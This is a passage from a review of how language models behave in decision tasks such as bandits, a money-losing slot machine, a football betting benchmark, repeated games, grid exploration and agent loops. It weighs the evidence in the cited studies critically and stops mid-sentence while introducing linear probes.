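A rule can predict an agent's choices well without describing how the agent makes them. For example, a learner that starts out believing every payoff probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely will, by Bayes' rule, estimate the probability as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s rewards in n tries. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the same estimates if Q starts at 0.5 and the learning rate on the nth try is 1/(n + 2). The Bayesian learner counts all its past results and the Rescorla-Wagner learner only adjusts a running value, but their choices can be identical. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) demonstrates this kind of equivalence in a simple bandit. In its simulations, fitting the choices reliably recovered a fixed learning rate only when that rate was fairly small.

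A language model can recalculate everything from the record in its prompt, so a good fit does not show that it carries a running value from one round to the next.

Parameters with the same name can also mean different things. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on a card game with four decks. All five chose better than people and had higher fitted "learning rates". But a high learning rate in that paper's formula makes old results keep their influence for longer, whereas in the Rescorla-Wagner rule it makes them fade faster.

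Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, show that people and models can make similar choices on average through different processes. They tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which answered with a single letter. In one task, option A always paid 0, while option B paid 1 in 90 percent of rounds and lost 10 in the rest, for an average of −0.1. People chose B 71 percent of the time and the models 74 to 90 percent, depending on the model and how it received the record of earlier rounds. Both people and models seemed to give too little weight to the rare loss.

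The models and people differed greatly in the order of their choices. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided B for one round and then returned to it. People were most willing to choose B three rounds after the loss and became more cautious later. A rule of choosing whichever option had the better outcome in the last round matched 78 to 91 percent of the models' choices across four tasks, but only 67 percent of people's.

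Choosing the option that paid more last time amounts to a learning rate of 1 with a very high β. Wang and colleagues estimated learning rates of 0.33 or less for models that also answered without reasoning. The two studies used different models, and they also gave different feedback. Horowitz and Plonsky showed the payoffs of both options, while Wang and colleagues showed only the payoff of the chosen one. A fitted learning rate therefore describes a model in a particular task and should not be treated as a fixed trait.

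## Repeated bets and repeated games

In a bandit task, earlier rewards are evidence about an option's next reward. For a gambler who already knows a slot machine's odds, earlier results don't help predict the next one. In a repeated game, earlier results show how the other player behaves, and that player may react to the model's choices. A model can therefore err by relying on earlier results too much or too little. Older models often kept making losing bets, and GPT-4 failed to take turns with a partner even though it could predict the partner's moves. Newer models handle single gambles much better, but several lost most of their money over a long series of bets.

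### A slot machine that loses money

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. Five of the models have no built-in extended reasoning, and in the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it can be switched on or off. In each round, the model could bet or stop. The game ended when it stopped or ran out of money.

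A bet won with probability 0.3 and paid back three times the stake. A $10 bet therefore gains $20 three times in ten and loses $10 otherwise, for an average result of

0.3 × $20 − 0.7 × $10 = −$1

Each dollar bet loses ten cents on average, regardless of the size of the bet or earlier results. A player who knows the odds and wants to keep as much money as possible should not bet at all.

In one version of the game, every bet was $10. In the other, the model chose a bet between $5 and $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each version, spread over 32 prompts.

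| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, own bets | Total bet per game, own bets | Average loss, own bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% | $128 | $11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% | $82 | $7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 48% | $177 | $27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 21% | $483 | $52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72% | $570 | $60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5% | $182 | $17 |

Arithmetic explains part of the difference between the two versions. With $10 bets, a player needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and the average fixed-bet game lasted between two and nine rounds. A model that made the same mistakes in both versions would still go bankrupt less often with fixed bets.

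The basic prompt did not state the odds, so a few test bets would have been reasonable exploration. But bankruptcies were also common when the prompt gave both the win rate and the payout. Llama went bankrupt in 79 percent of those games, Claude in 32 percent and GPT-4o-mini in 25 percent. Each model went bankrupt more often with these prompts than with the others. The 32 prompts covered every combination of five optional additions, so the other three additions, such as an instruction to set a target, were equally common in both groups. Among prompts with the same total number of additions, those that stated both the win rate and the payout had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower. But those prompts necessarily contained fewer of the other three additions, so it is unclear whether the information itself reduced bankruptcies.

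### Addiction or a poor stopping rule

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of choices that resembles the clinical signs of problem gambling, such as betting more after a loss. They do not claim that a model feels craving. The basic prompt mentions a casino but not addiction, so the word "addiction" did not cause the behavior.

A bad rule for when to stop is enough to explain the bankruptcies, even without addiction. An agent that always bets $10 and stops only when it has doubled its money or lost everything goes bankrupt about 75 percent of the time at these odds, close to Llama's rate, even though it never raises a bet after a loss.

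A further experiment with Llama supports this explanation. When every bet was $70, the model bet again after only 18 percent of first losses and went bankrupt in 2 percent of games. When it chose one bet size at the start and kept it for the whole game, it went bankrupt in only 5 percent. When it could choose a new amount up to $70 in every round, it always bet again after a first loss, played 16 rounds on average and went bankrupt in 85 percent of games, even though its average bet was only $31. The option of a smaller bet seems to have kept it playing when it would otherwise have stopped.

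It is less clear that the models raised their bets because they had lost. When they chose their own bets, the share of their money that they bet rose by an average of 58 percent after a loss and 28 percent after a win. However, this measure counts every decrease as zero, so a player that picked $10 or $20 at random would show a rise of about 25 percent without reacting to results. A loss also shrinks the balance, which makes the same bet a larger share of it. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different simulated casino, where GPT-4.1 playing a person of middling wealth bet about $30 after two or more wins and $25 after losses.

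Telling the models when to stop had a clearer benefit than telling them the odds. Lee and colleagues told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is the best choice. With bets of up to $70, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32 to 2 percent and Gemma's from 15 to 0. Llama's fell from 82 to 47 percent, so it often kept playing even after being told that stopping was best.

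In a second task, the models chose between leaving with their money and three gambles that all lost money on average. Asking them to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 percent, though it made little difference for Llama and Gemma. Models given this instruction also raised their stated target in about 25 to 37 percent of games, and a target that rises as the player approaches it no longer works as a stopping rule.

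### Newer models on single gambles

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models are more consistent and closer to risk-neutral, which means choosing the option with the higher average payoff. Its tasks are single hypothetical choices. In the basic task, a model chooses between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The researchers repeated each question 50 times to measure consistency, but the model never learned the result of a gamble. It had no streak to react to and didn't have to decide when to stop.

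They estimated the sure amount that each model valued as highly as the gamble. Without built-in reasoning, this was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that takes the gamble over 9 tokens but not over 10 scores about 9.5. GPT-5.6's result is therefore as close to risk-neutral as the test can measure.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more consistent because they more often calculate the average payoff, which doesn't depend on how the question is worded. This fits their finding that older models were closer to neutral when the prompt made the calculation easier, either by letting them reason in writing or by showing all the sure amounts together.

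There were exceptions among the 2026 models, which ran with their default reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 was more sensitive to wording than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and it was strongly cautious in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In a test with larger sums, all four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. For gambles worth $10 million on average, GPT-5.6 Sol would give up about 8 percent of that value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 24 percent.

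A model that knew the odds and calculated average payoffs would stop playing the slot machine at once. Answering single questions well does not guarantee that a model will stop. GPT-4.1-mini, which appears in both studies, was close to neutral on the single gamble, at 10.02 tokens, but bet an average of $82 per game on the slot machine when it chose its own bets. The comparison is not exact, since only a quarter of the slot-machine prompts stated both odds. There seems to be no published slot-machine test of the newest models.

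### A season of football bets

The closest test of stronger models is *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a harder task in which past results do matter. Models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. They ran at their maximum reasoning settings, could write code and received new match data after each match day. They had to place at least one bet every match day, but it could be tiny.

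The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet. If a bet wins with probability p and a win earns r times the stake, the share of one's money to bet is

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

On the slot machine, r is 2 and p is 0.3, so f is −0.05. Because f is negative, the player should not bet. Football is harder because the bettor has to estimate p, and an estimate that is slightly too high makes a losing bet look good.

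All five models lost money on average over five runs each. GPT-5.4 lost 8 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11 percent, GLM-5 lost 52 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 66 percent and Kimi K2.5 lost 90 percent. In 6 of the 25 runs, the model lost everything.

Some of these losses have causes other than decision bias. The bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5 percent, and the models' forecasts were worse than the market's. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for the Kelly criterion but never used it because of repeated formatting errors. It then accidentally bet 98 percent of its remaining money.

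Failure to learn from losses also played a part. Models lost an average of 11 percent in runs where they kept updating their method and 70 percent in runs where they never did. The updating runs came mainly from the two strongest models, so other differences in skill may explain much of this gap. In one updating run, GPT-5.4 concluded from its results that it could not beat the market and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season, which was as close to stopping as the rules allowed.

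### Unforgiving play in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a repeated game, a player's choices can change what the other player does next. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four other early models, which answered without writing out any reasoning first. Each game lasted ten rounds, as the prompt stated. The table gives the payoffs in the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, with the model's points first.

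| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Model defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

One of GPT-4's opponents was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every later round. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the story around the game did not make it reliably forgiving.

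This seemingly harsh play earned GPT-4 90 points, with 0 in the first round and 10 in each of the others. It would have scored 72 if it had cooperated throughout. The program it played against ended with 10 points instead of 82.

In theory, both players should also defect in every round when they know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both should defect then. Cooperating in round nine therefore cannot earn any goodwill, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. GPT-4 was probably not reasoning this way, since it opened by cooperating and did not adjust its play when Akata and colleagues varied the chance of another round. Its unforgiving play is therefore a regular pattern, but not a bias in the sense of departing from what the task rewards.

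GPT-4 began cooperating again when told in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. This is sensible if a single defection might have been an accident.

Newer models seem more cooperative. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias toward cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Cooperating with a partner who cooperates can be the best strategy when the players don't know when the game will end. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treated cooperation rates of about 90 percent as a departure from the theory for games with a known end. A later version withdrew that comparison because the prompt had never told the models how the length was set.

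### Failure to take turns

GPT-4's play was clearly a mistake in another game, the Battle of the Sexes, where two players each choose football or ballet and score only if their choices match. Football gives the first player 10 points and the second 7, while ballet gives the first 7 and the second 10. People often solve this by taking turns.

Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, starting with football, GPT-4's favorite. GPT-4 chose football in all ten rounds. It matched the program in five of them and scored 50 points. Alternating in step with the program would have earned 85.

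GPT-4's play would have been right against a partner who chose at random, because football would have earned an average of 5 points per round and ballet 3.5. But GPT-4 ignored the order of the partner's moves, which matters a great deal in this game, unlike in an ordinary bandit.

GPT-4 could recognize the pattern. When asked to predict the partner's next move, it answered correctly from the fifth round onward, or from the third when the prompt described a game between two other players. But it was asked for these predictions separately from its own moves, so it may not have made them when choosing how to play.

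The researchers therefore asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 then began alternating in the fifth round and matched its partner in eight of ten rounds, which raised its score from 50 to 71.

The method also worked with human partners. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played the Battle of the Sexes with the prompted version coordinated more often and scored about 0.7 points more per round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt slightly increased joint cooperation but did not significantly change people's scores.

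### Choosing which model to ask

When a model can pass work to other models, choosing a partner becomes a bandit task. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model delegated arithmetic questions to one of two peers. In the main test, peer A answered correctly 60 percent of the time and peer B 50 percent. These probabilities were fixed, so the peers did not learn or react. Each model played 30 runs of 50 rounds.

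The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and the reasoning model GPT-5. In the prompt, they told the models to reason carefully, listed each peer's success rate and number of tries, and warned that a peer with very few tries might be underexplored. The prompt offered the same kinds of help as the one prompt that had worked for GPT-4 in the earlier five-arm bandit.

All three models still tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay there. They chose peer A almost every time in many runs and almost never in many others. UCB's choices were less extreme and leaned toward the better peer.

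The models stopped comparing the peers early, which is stronger evidence of bias than settling on peer B. The peers are so similar that settling on B is not by itself a sign of poor exploration. Even if a model tried each peer 25 times, B would have the better record about one time in five. A model that always chose B would also lose only about five correct answers in 50 rounds.

A test with a larger gap between the peers gave a more worrying result. When peer A was right only 10 percent of the time and peer B 50 percent, Qwen still often gave A nearly all the questions, which lost it about 20 correct answers per run. Choi and colleagues attribute this to overreaction to early results, but a preference for the peer listed first seems more likely, because A's early results would mostly have been failures and should have led the model to switch. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two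 models, though it too often settled on one peer after little testing.

A final experiment tested whether Qwen lacked a good rule for choosing or could not apply one. The two peers had success rates of 60 and 40 percent, and in 50 percent of runs Qwen chose the worse one in most of the last ten rounds. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt reduced this share to 23 percent, and adding scores calculated by a program reduced it to zero. Qwen could follow the scores but could not reliably calculate them. Choi and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with GPT-5, which should find the arithmetic much easier.

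## Behavior in simulated worlds and on websites

A slight preference for one direction can leave an agent stuck in a corner for a hundred moves. In text mazes, several language models revealed less of the map than an agent moving at random, while GPT-5 revealed nearly all of it. The largest models rarely loop on short tasks, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro repeats useless actions on some long ones.

### How these settings differ from bandits

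In a simulated world or on a website, each action changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice, whereas a bandit offers the same arms in every round. A robot that enters a dead end needs several moves to get out, and a shopping agent that opens the wrong product page has to go back before it can try another.

Much of the situation is also often hidden, so the agent depends on its record of what it has seen. *TIDE* measured this by removing the record of earlier steps from the prompt and scoring agents from 0 to 100 on how many tasks they solved and how quickly. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes in it and can see the whole map, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.0 with the record and 73.3 without it. In AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores where objects may be out of sight in drawers and cabinets, its score fell from 62.9 to 0.7 without the record.

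### A preference for up and right

Sandfuchs and colleagues had nine models steer a simulated robot on a 19×21 grid. The robot's position is always visible to the model, but each move reveals only the 5×5 block of cells around it. At each step the model moves the robot up, down, left or right. It has 400 steps either to reveal the whole map or to reach a goal whose position is visible. The study used three fixed layouts: an easy one with a single barrier, a medium one with an S-shaped channel, and a hard maze.

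The table shows the average share of cells revealed in the exploration task when the prompt gave no examples of moves. The prompt allowed no output except the move, so the models without built-in reasoning could not reason in writing.

| Model | Built-in reasoning | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | medium effort | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini | medium effort | 99% | 99% | 63% |
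| GPT-OSS-120B | yes | 100% | 99.5% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 44% | 42% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 43% | 23% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | can be switched on or off | 53% | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral Large | no | 30% | 29% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 40% | 17% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 35% | 16% | 16% |
| Random moves | none | 54% | 46% | 36% |

Sandfuchs and colleagues noticed that the models tended to move up and right, and that many then repeated the same moves for tens of steps, sometimes more than 100. The preference was strongest in the exploration task and in the models without built-in reasoning. They do not report how often each model chose each direction, so we can't tell how large the preference was.

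Their summary describes reasoning models more favorably than their tables support. They write that these models reliably reach the goal in all three layouts, but only GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B did so. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-235B failed in most runs of almost every navigation test. They also name Qwen3-235B as the only reasoning model with a marked direction preference, yet QwQ-32B revealed less of each of the three grids than random moves did, which could reflect a similar preference or have other causes.

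GPT-5-mini revealed 99 percent of the medium grid when exploring but never reached the goal there. It could clearly find its way around, so it may have kept returning to the same dead end because the goal was visible.

GPT-5 took 48 steps to reach that goal, while the shortest path takes 25 according to the table (24 according to the text). The extra steps don't necessarily reflect a bias, because an agent that cannot see the whole map cannot know the shortest path.

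### How a corner becomes a trap

Suppose a model moves a robot up or right with a probability of 45 percent each, and down or left with 5 percent each, wherever the robot is. In open space, the robot drifts toward the upper right. In a corner with walls above and to the right, nine out of ten moves leave it where it is. If it steps down, its next move is nine times as likely to be back up as further down.

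Each extra cell of distance from the upper wall is therefore nine times rarer. If there is enough open space around the corner, the share of time that the robot spends d cells below its highest possible position is

(8/9) × (1/9)^d

The same holds for its distance from the right-hand wall. In the long run, the robot spends (8/9)², or 79 percent, of its time in the corner cell. It is three or more cells below the corner in only one step out of 729. The robot sees two cells in every direction, so these short trips soon reveal nothing new. A robot that picks all four directions equally often does not favor any corner, so random moves can work better than a preference that looks purposeful.

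A language model may do worse than this calculation suggests. A blocked move leaves the map unchanged, so the next prompt is nearly identical to the last and will probably get the same answer. With only the last two maps in the prompt, a model could not distinguish its second collision from its fiftieth. This short record may explain some of the very long loops, though longer records had also led to looping.

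In the medium grid, one such corner is where the right-hand obstacle meets the outer wall. Runs that got stuck there revealed 16 to 25 percent of the cells, and Llama's average was 16 percent.

Adding five examples of moves to the prompt, including a collision with a wall, helped some models. In the medium grid, QwQ-32B's coverage rose from 23 to 68 percent and Gemma's from 17 to 44 percent, but Llama's rose only to 19 percent. In the easy navigation task, Llama always reached the goal without the examples but did so in only 38 percent of runs with them.

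### Whether the map explains the pattern

The three layouts never changed, so the starting position could account for some of the preference. In the medium grid's example prompt, the robot is in the lower half and the goal is near the top, so moving up is sensible. A robot that starts low on the map also has more unexplored cells above it than below.

This is a weaker explanation for moving right, and it does not explain why a model keeps pushing against a wall it can see. The order of the options doesn't easily explain the behavior either, since the prompt listed them as down, right, up and left, and gave "down" as its example of a correctly formatted answer.

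Rotating or mirroring the maps would do much to show whether models move up and right because of the layout. If a model still moved up and right on a map rotated 180 degrees, the cause would have to be the model or the wording of the prompt, while a switch to down and left would mean the layout was the cause. Sandfuchs and colleagues report no such test.

### Preferring a direction or a word

Models show a similar preference without any map. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pictures of four arrows and asked them to pick a direction at random. The models answered 50 times per picture without reasoning. They mostly favored the right and up arrows, whether the arrows were arranged in a cross, in four quadrants or in a row. However, Doubao,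 Grok and Kimi sometimes chose left more often than right, and in one case Kimi mostly chose down.

No arrow was better than another, so this experiment shows how models choose between equally good options. A robot in unexplored space often has several moves that are about equally good, and the same preference could start its drift toward a corner. Once the robot is against a wall, its moves are no longer equally good, because a blocked move is clearly worse than a free one.

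In the grid task, the word "up" always goes with movement toward the top of the map, so a model that favors "up" could be preferring either the word or the movement. Relabeling the directions separates the two preferences. Redmond, Tito Cruz and colleagues (2026) did this in *MaRiO*, using multiple-choice questions about pictures of one scene from several viewpoints. At first, north meant forward, east right, south backward and west left. They then shifted all four meanings by a quarter turn.

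If "west" becomes the word for forward, a model that favors going forward should switch from choosing "north" too often to choosing "west" too often, while a model that favors the word "north" should keep choosing it. LLaVA-Video-7B and Ovis2.5-9B changed their answers as expected if they favor a direction, while InternVL3-8B and mPLUG-Owl3 kept favoring the same words. All four are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their preferences evidently don't have a single source, and the up and right preference in the grids could also differ in kind from model to model.

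Redmond and colleagues also mirrored the pictures and swapped "left" and "right" in the text, which should not change a question's difficulty. Across 15 open models, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points on navigation questions about directions and by 0.1 points on questions about obstacles, where only the picture changed. The wording seems to matter more than the picture, but the effect is small.

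### Loops in games and on a shopping site

*TIDE* measured loops in more settings with its Loop Ratio, the share of actions that repeat a circuit the agent has just completed. An action that changes nothing counts as a one-step circuit, so a robot that keeps pushing against a wall counts as looping from its second push. The table includes WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent searches for a product that fits a request.

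| Model | Reasoning | FrozenLake | Sudoku | AlfWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | off | 32.0% | 22.5% | 0.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | on | 9.8% | 34.3% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | off | 37.7% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | on | 5.3% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Phi-4 | off | 24.3% | 21.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Phi-4 | on | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | off | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
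| Gemini 2.5 Pro | on | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The largest models almost never looped. *TIDE* presents this as a steady benefit of size, but Qwen3-30B looped more than Qwen3-4B in FrozenLake when neither model used reasoning. Reasoning greatly reduced loops in FrozenLake, but Qwen3-4B looped more in Sudoku with reasoning on, and the reasoning version of Phi-4 looped far more on the shopping site. Looping doesn't require hidden information, since rates were high in FrozenLake even though the agent sees the whole map.

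Models were more certain of their actions inside loops than outside them, and *TIDE* concludes that most loops come from overconfidence. But the loops could equally cause the certainty, because a model is more likely to repeat text that has already been repeated.

*TIDE* also examined recorded runs on OSWorld, where agents operate desktop programs. For most agents, about half of the looping actions were clicks, often repeated attempts to press a button that the agent kept missing. In those cases, the agent may have chosen the right action but aimed badly.

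### Less accurate feedback and fewer loops

*Probing an Embodied LLM* describes an agent that solved a mechanical puzzle in fewer moves when its information was less accurate. The puzzle was a lockbox with four sliding or turning parts that block one another in a hidden pattern, and the agent had 20 moves to free one particular part. With a real robot, the reasoning model o1 succeeded in eight of ten trials with every kind of input. It achieved all eight successes within 11 moves when it saw camera images, and within 15 when it received an exact description of every part. It misjudged the results of 22 percent of its moves with images and 5 percent with the exact description.

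The researchers suspected that the errors were helping. To test this, they gave GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, exact descriptions in a simulation and randomly reversed the reported results of some moves. GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23 percent of trials with no reversals and in about 66 percent when 40 percent of the reports were reversed. It must have been making poor use of accurate feedback, since it did much better when the reports were little more reliable than a coin toss.

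Loops may be the reason. When a part does not move, an accurate report describes the same situation as before, so little in the prompt would lead the model to choose differently, as with the unchanged map in a corner. A false report at least changes the prompt. About 80 percent of trials with accurate reports contained a loop, and the share was roughly a quarter lower when 40 percent of the reports were reversed. Sets of trials with more loops also tended to have less success (r = −0.69, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

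The false reports caused the rise in success, since the researchers controlled how many there were. But they only observed the loops, so the correlation doesn't prove that fewer loops led to more success. False reports may have changed GPT-4o's choices in other useful ways. Success can also reduce the number of loops, since a trial ends when the puzzle is solved, leaving fewer moves in which to loop. A direct test would keep the reports accurate and have a program block repeated series of moves. The researchers also acknowledge that both models are old.

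### Household searches that follow old routes

Some agents repeat a whole search plan. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini look for objects in simulated homes with different layouts. Only 21 percent of its action sequences were distinct, compared with 50 percent for the researchers' own method, which keeps explicit estimates of where the object might be.

Repeating a plan isn't always a mistake. If mugs are usually in kitchens, an agent looking for one should check the kitchen first in every home. The better evidence of a fixed habit comes from a model that Bae and colleagues trained further on expert searches. In homes with similar rooms but with the objects in different places, it repeated room sequences from that training in 84.5 percent of cases. The paper presents this figure as a share of all searches in the text but as part of a breakdown of failures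 in a caption, so the exact rate is uncertain. The model learned these routes from a narrow set of expert runs, so the result is weak evidence about habits that come from pretraining.

Fixed plans also did fairly well in the researchers' comparison of search rules. An agent that never updated its initial guesses about where things are succeeded in 83 percent of tasks, against 75 percent for one that checked unexplored places at random. In these homes, updating the guesses after each search did not raise the success rate, but it cut the average number of steps from 14.5 to 11.7. The full method, which also chose places for the information they would provide, succeeded in 87 percent of tasks.

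### Newer agents on long tasks

Chen and colleagues also ran their tool-use experiments on newer and larger models. In one example of these models' loops, Qwen3-8B had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It requested the next unvisited server three times without marking the one it had received as visited, so it got the same answer each time.

When the record of a long task no longer fits in the prompt, the program running the model replaces the older steps with a summary. Summarizing raised the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with at least one useless repeat from 29 to 57 percent. Summarizing when the record was half as long raised it to 65 percent.

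All three Gemini models that Chen and colleagues tested both ways also looped more with summaries than with the full record. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest loop rate with the full record, but its rate nearly tripled with summaries. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because it counted only runs long enough to need a summary as summary runs, and longer runs have more chances to repeat something.

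With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48 percent of the runs that contained a loop and 12 percent of those that did not. As with the lockbox, this does not show how many failures the loops caused, since a difficult task could cause both loops and failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also no longer among the strongest models.

Some endless loops come from the program that runs the agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how an agent can keep calling tools indefinitely without a limit on turns, time or cost. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, likewise argues that success depends on the whole system rather than any single component.

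In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, the model often had the information it needed to avoid repeating an action. Qwen3-8B still looped in 52 to 63 percent of runs when its summaries kept an explicit record of past actions. With ordinary summaries, it repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in the prompt in a quarter of runs.

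## What reasoning traces and internal activations show

An agent may choose badly because it has not worked out which action is better, or because it has worked this out but does something else. Researchers call the second case the knowing-doing gap. Gemma 2 27B and three newer open models show signs of this gap. But stronger models that search for proteins and materials mostly seem to lack the skill to find informative experiments, and some wrong moves in grids may come from an inaccurate internal map.

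Researchers look for a model's knowledge in the text it writes before acting and in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the prompt.

### Correct calculations followed by greedy choices

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate a score for each button and choose accordingly. The model could write up to 2,048 tokens per round, eight times their usual limit. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the correct button the highest score, even when the numbers were wrong.

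A choice counted as optimal if the arm had the highest true UCB score, and as greedy if it only had the highest score among the arms tried so far. The model's calculations were correct 87 percent of the time, but after a correct calculation it took the greedy action 58 percent of the time and the optimal one 21 percent. The paper reports these figures inconsistently: its introduction gives 64 percent for greedy actions, and one caption implies that 58 and 21 percent are shares of all rounds, which would make them 67 and 24 percent of the rounds with a correct calculation. On either reading of the 58 and 21 percent figures, greedy choices were almost three times as common as optimal ones.

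All the greedy choices must have come while at least one arm was untried, because once the model has tried every arm, the greedy and optimal actions are the same, and the researchers counted that action as optimal. UCB gives an untried arm an infinite score, so in those rounds the model could find the right action without arithmetic, by noticing an arm it had never tried. The 87 percent is therefore weak evidence that Gemma can calculate UCB scores, but its failure to choose the correct action is striking because that action was so easy to identify.

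In the paper's example, Gemma had pressed the blue button four times and the green button seven times, and had not pressed the others. It gave green a score of 1.47 and blue a score of 1.17, though the formula gives about 1.6 for both. It gave the other buttons a score of infinity and wrote that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green.

The mistake in this example occurs in the written reasoning, between the scores and the conclusion, and the action matches the conclusion. That looks more like bad reasoning than a failure to act on good reasoning. A single example can't show which is more common, and Schmied and colleagues did not repeat the test with a reasoning model.

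### Plans to explore and the experiments chosen

Akke and colleagues compared the plans of GPT-5.4 and four other recent models with their actions in the biochemical searches. The models used extended reasoning, at medium effort where that setting existed. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning that preceded each batch of experiments and rated how much of the plan was exploration. About 92 percent of the reasoning traces mentioned exploring.

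The researchers then measured how exploratory the chosen candidates were. Each candidate has several components, such as the solvent in a reaction or the amino acid at one position in a protein.

- Novelty is the share of components in which a candidate differs from the most similar one already tested.
- Rarity is higher when the candidate's components have seldom appeared in earlier tests.
- Coverage gain is the increase in the share of all component options tried at least once.

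Each measure was compared with its value for a random pick from the untested candidates and adjusted for the stage of the search, since exploring is easier at the start. Stated intent to explore had no detectable correlation with novelty or rarity, and only a weak positive one with coverage gain.

Yet the models did act on their plans in a narrow sense. In 94 percent of the cases where a model proposed exploring something, the batch included at least one of the options it had named. Suppose a reaction has five components and the model plans to explore a new solvent. It can carry out this plan by changing only the solvent in a reaction already tested, but the novelty is then at most 0.2. Akke and colleagues therefore describe a gap in competence rather than a gap between intention and action.

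To compare the models with standard strategies, they fitted a statistical model to the results so far. For every untested candidate it gave a predicted value μ and an uncertainty σ. They then estimated how strongly each quantity attracted an agent's choices:

P(candidate) ∝ exp(Vμ + Uσ)

The greedy strategy ignores σ, while the paper's version of UCB picks the highest μ + 2σ. The language models had a lower U than either, at around −3, which means they avoided uncertain candidates. Their novelty was also the lowest, at roughly 0.3 below that of random picks, compared with about 0.25 below for the greedy strategy and 0.15 below for UCB. Scoring below random picks is not a fault in itself, because random picks ignore the results, but scoring below the greedy strategy is more worrying because that strategy is not designed to explore.

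Akke and colleagues blame the list of past results in the prompt, which seems to draw the models toward candidates similar to those already listed. They tested this by giving the models a tool that ran the statistical model, then removing the list so that the models could learn from past results only through the tool. With the tool, plans to explore were associated with higher scores on all three measures. Removing the list strengthened this association and raised U to about the level of Thompson sampling.

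This is good evidence that the list affects the choices. However, a model without the list depends more on the tool's suggestions, so some of the extra exploration may come from the tool rather than the model. The researchers also detected no overall change in the quality of the results.

One case looks more like a knowing-doing gap. The best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) for one reaction was the little-known CgMe-PPh. When GPT-5.4 named this ligand, it often described it as a possible "high-value exploration target", but chose it only 41 percent of the time. Three of the other models chose it 64 to 95 percent of the time after naming it. But GPT-5.4 named the ligand in only 23 percent of rounds, so it usually did not consider it.

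The prompt included the instruction to "maximize discovery potential". Some mentions of exploration could just repeat it, so the 92 percent figure is weaker evidence that the models really intended to explore.

### Reading the value of an action from activations

A model may also have information that it never writes down. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and in each layer it represents every token by a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a formula that predicts something from these numbers with a weighted sum:

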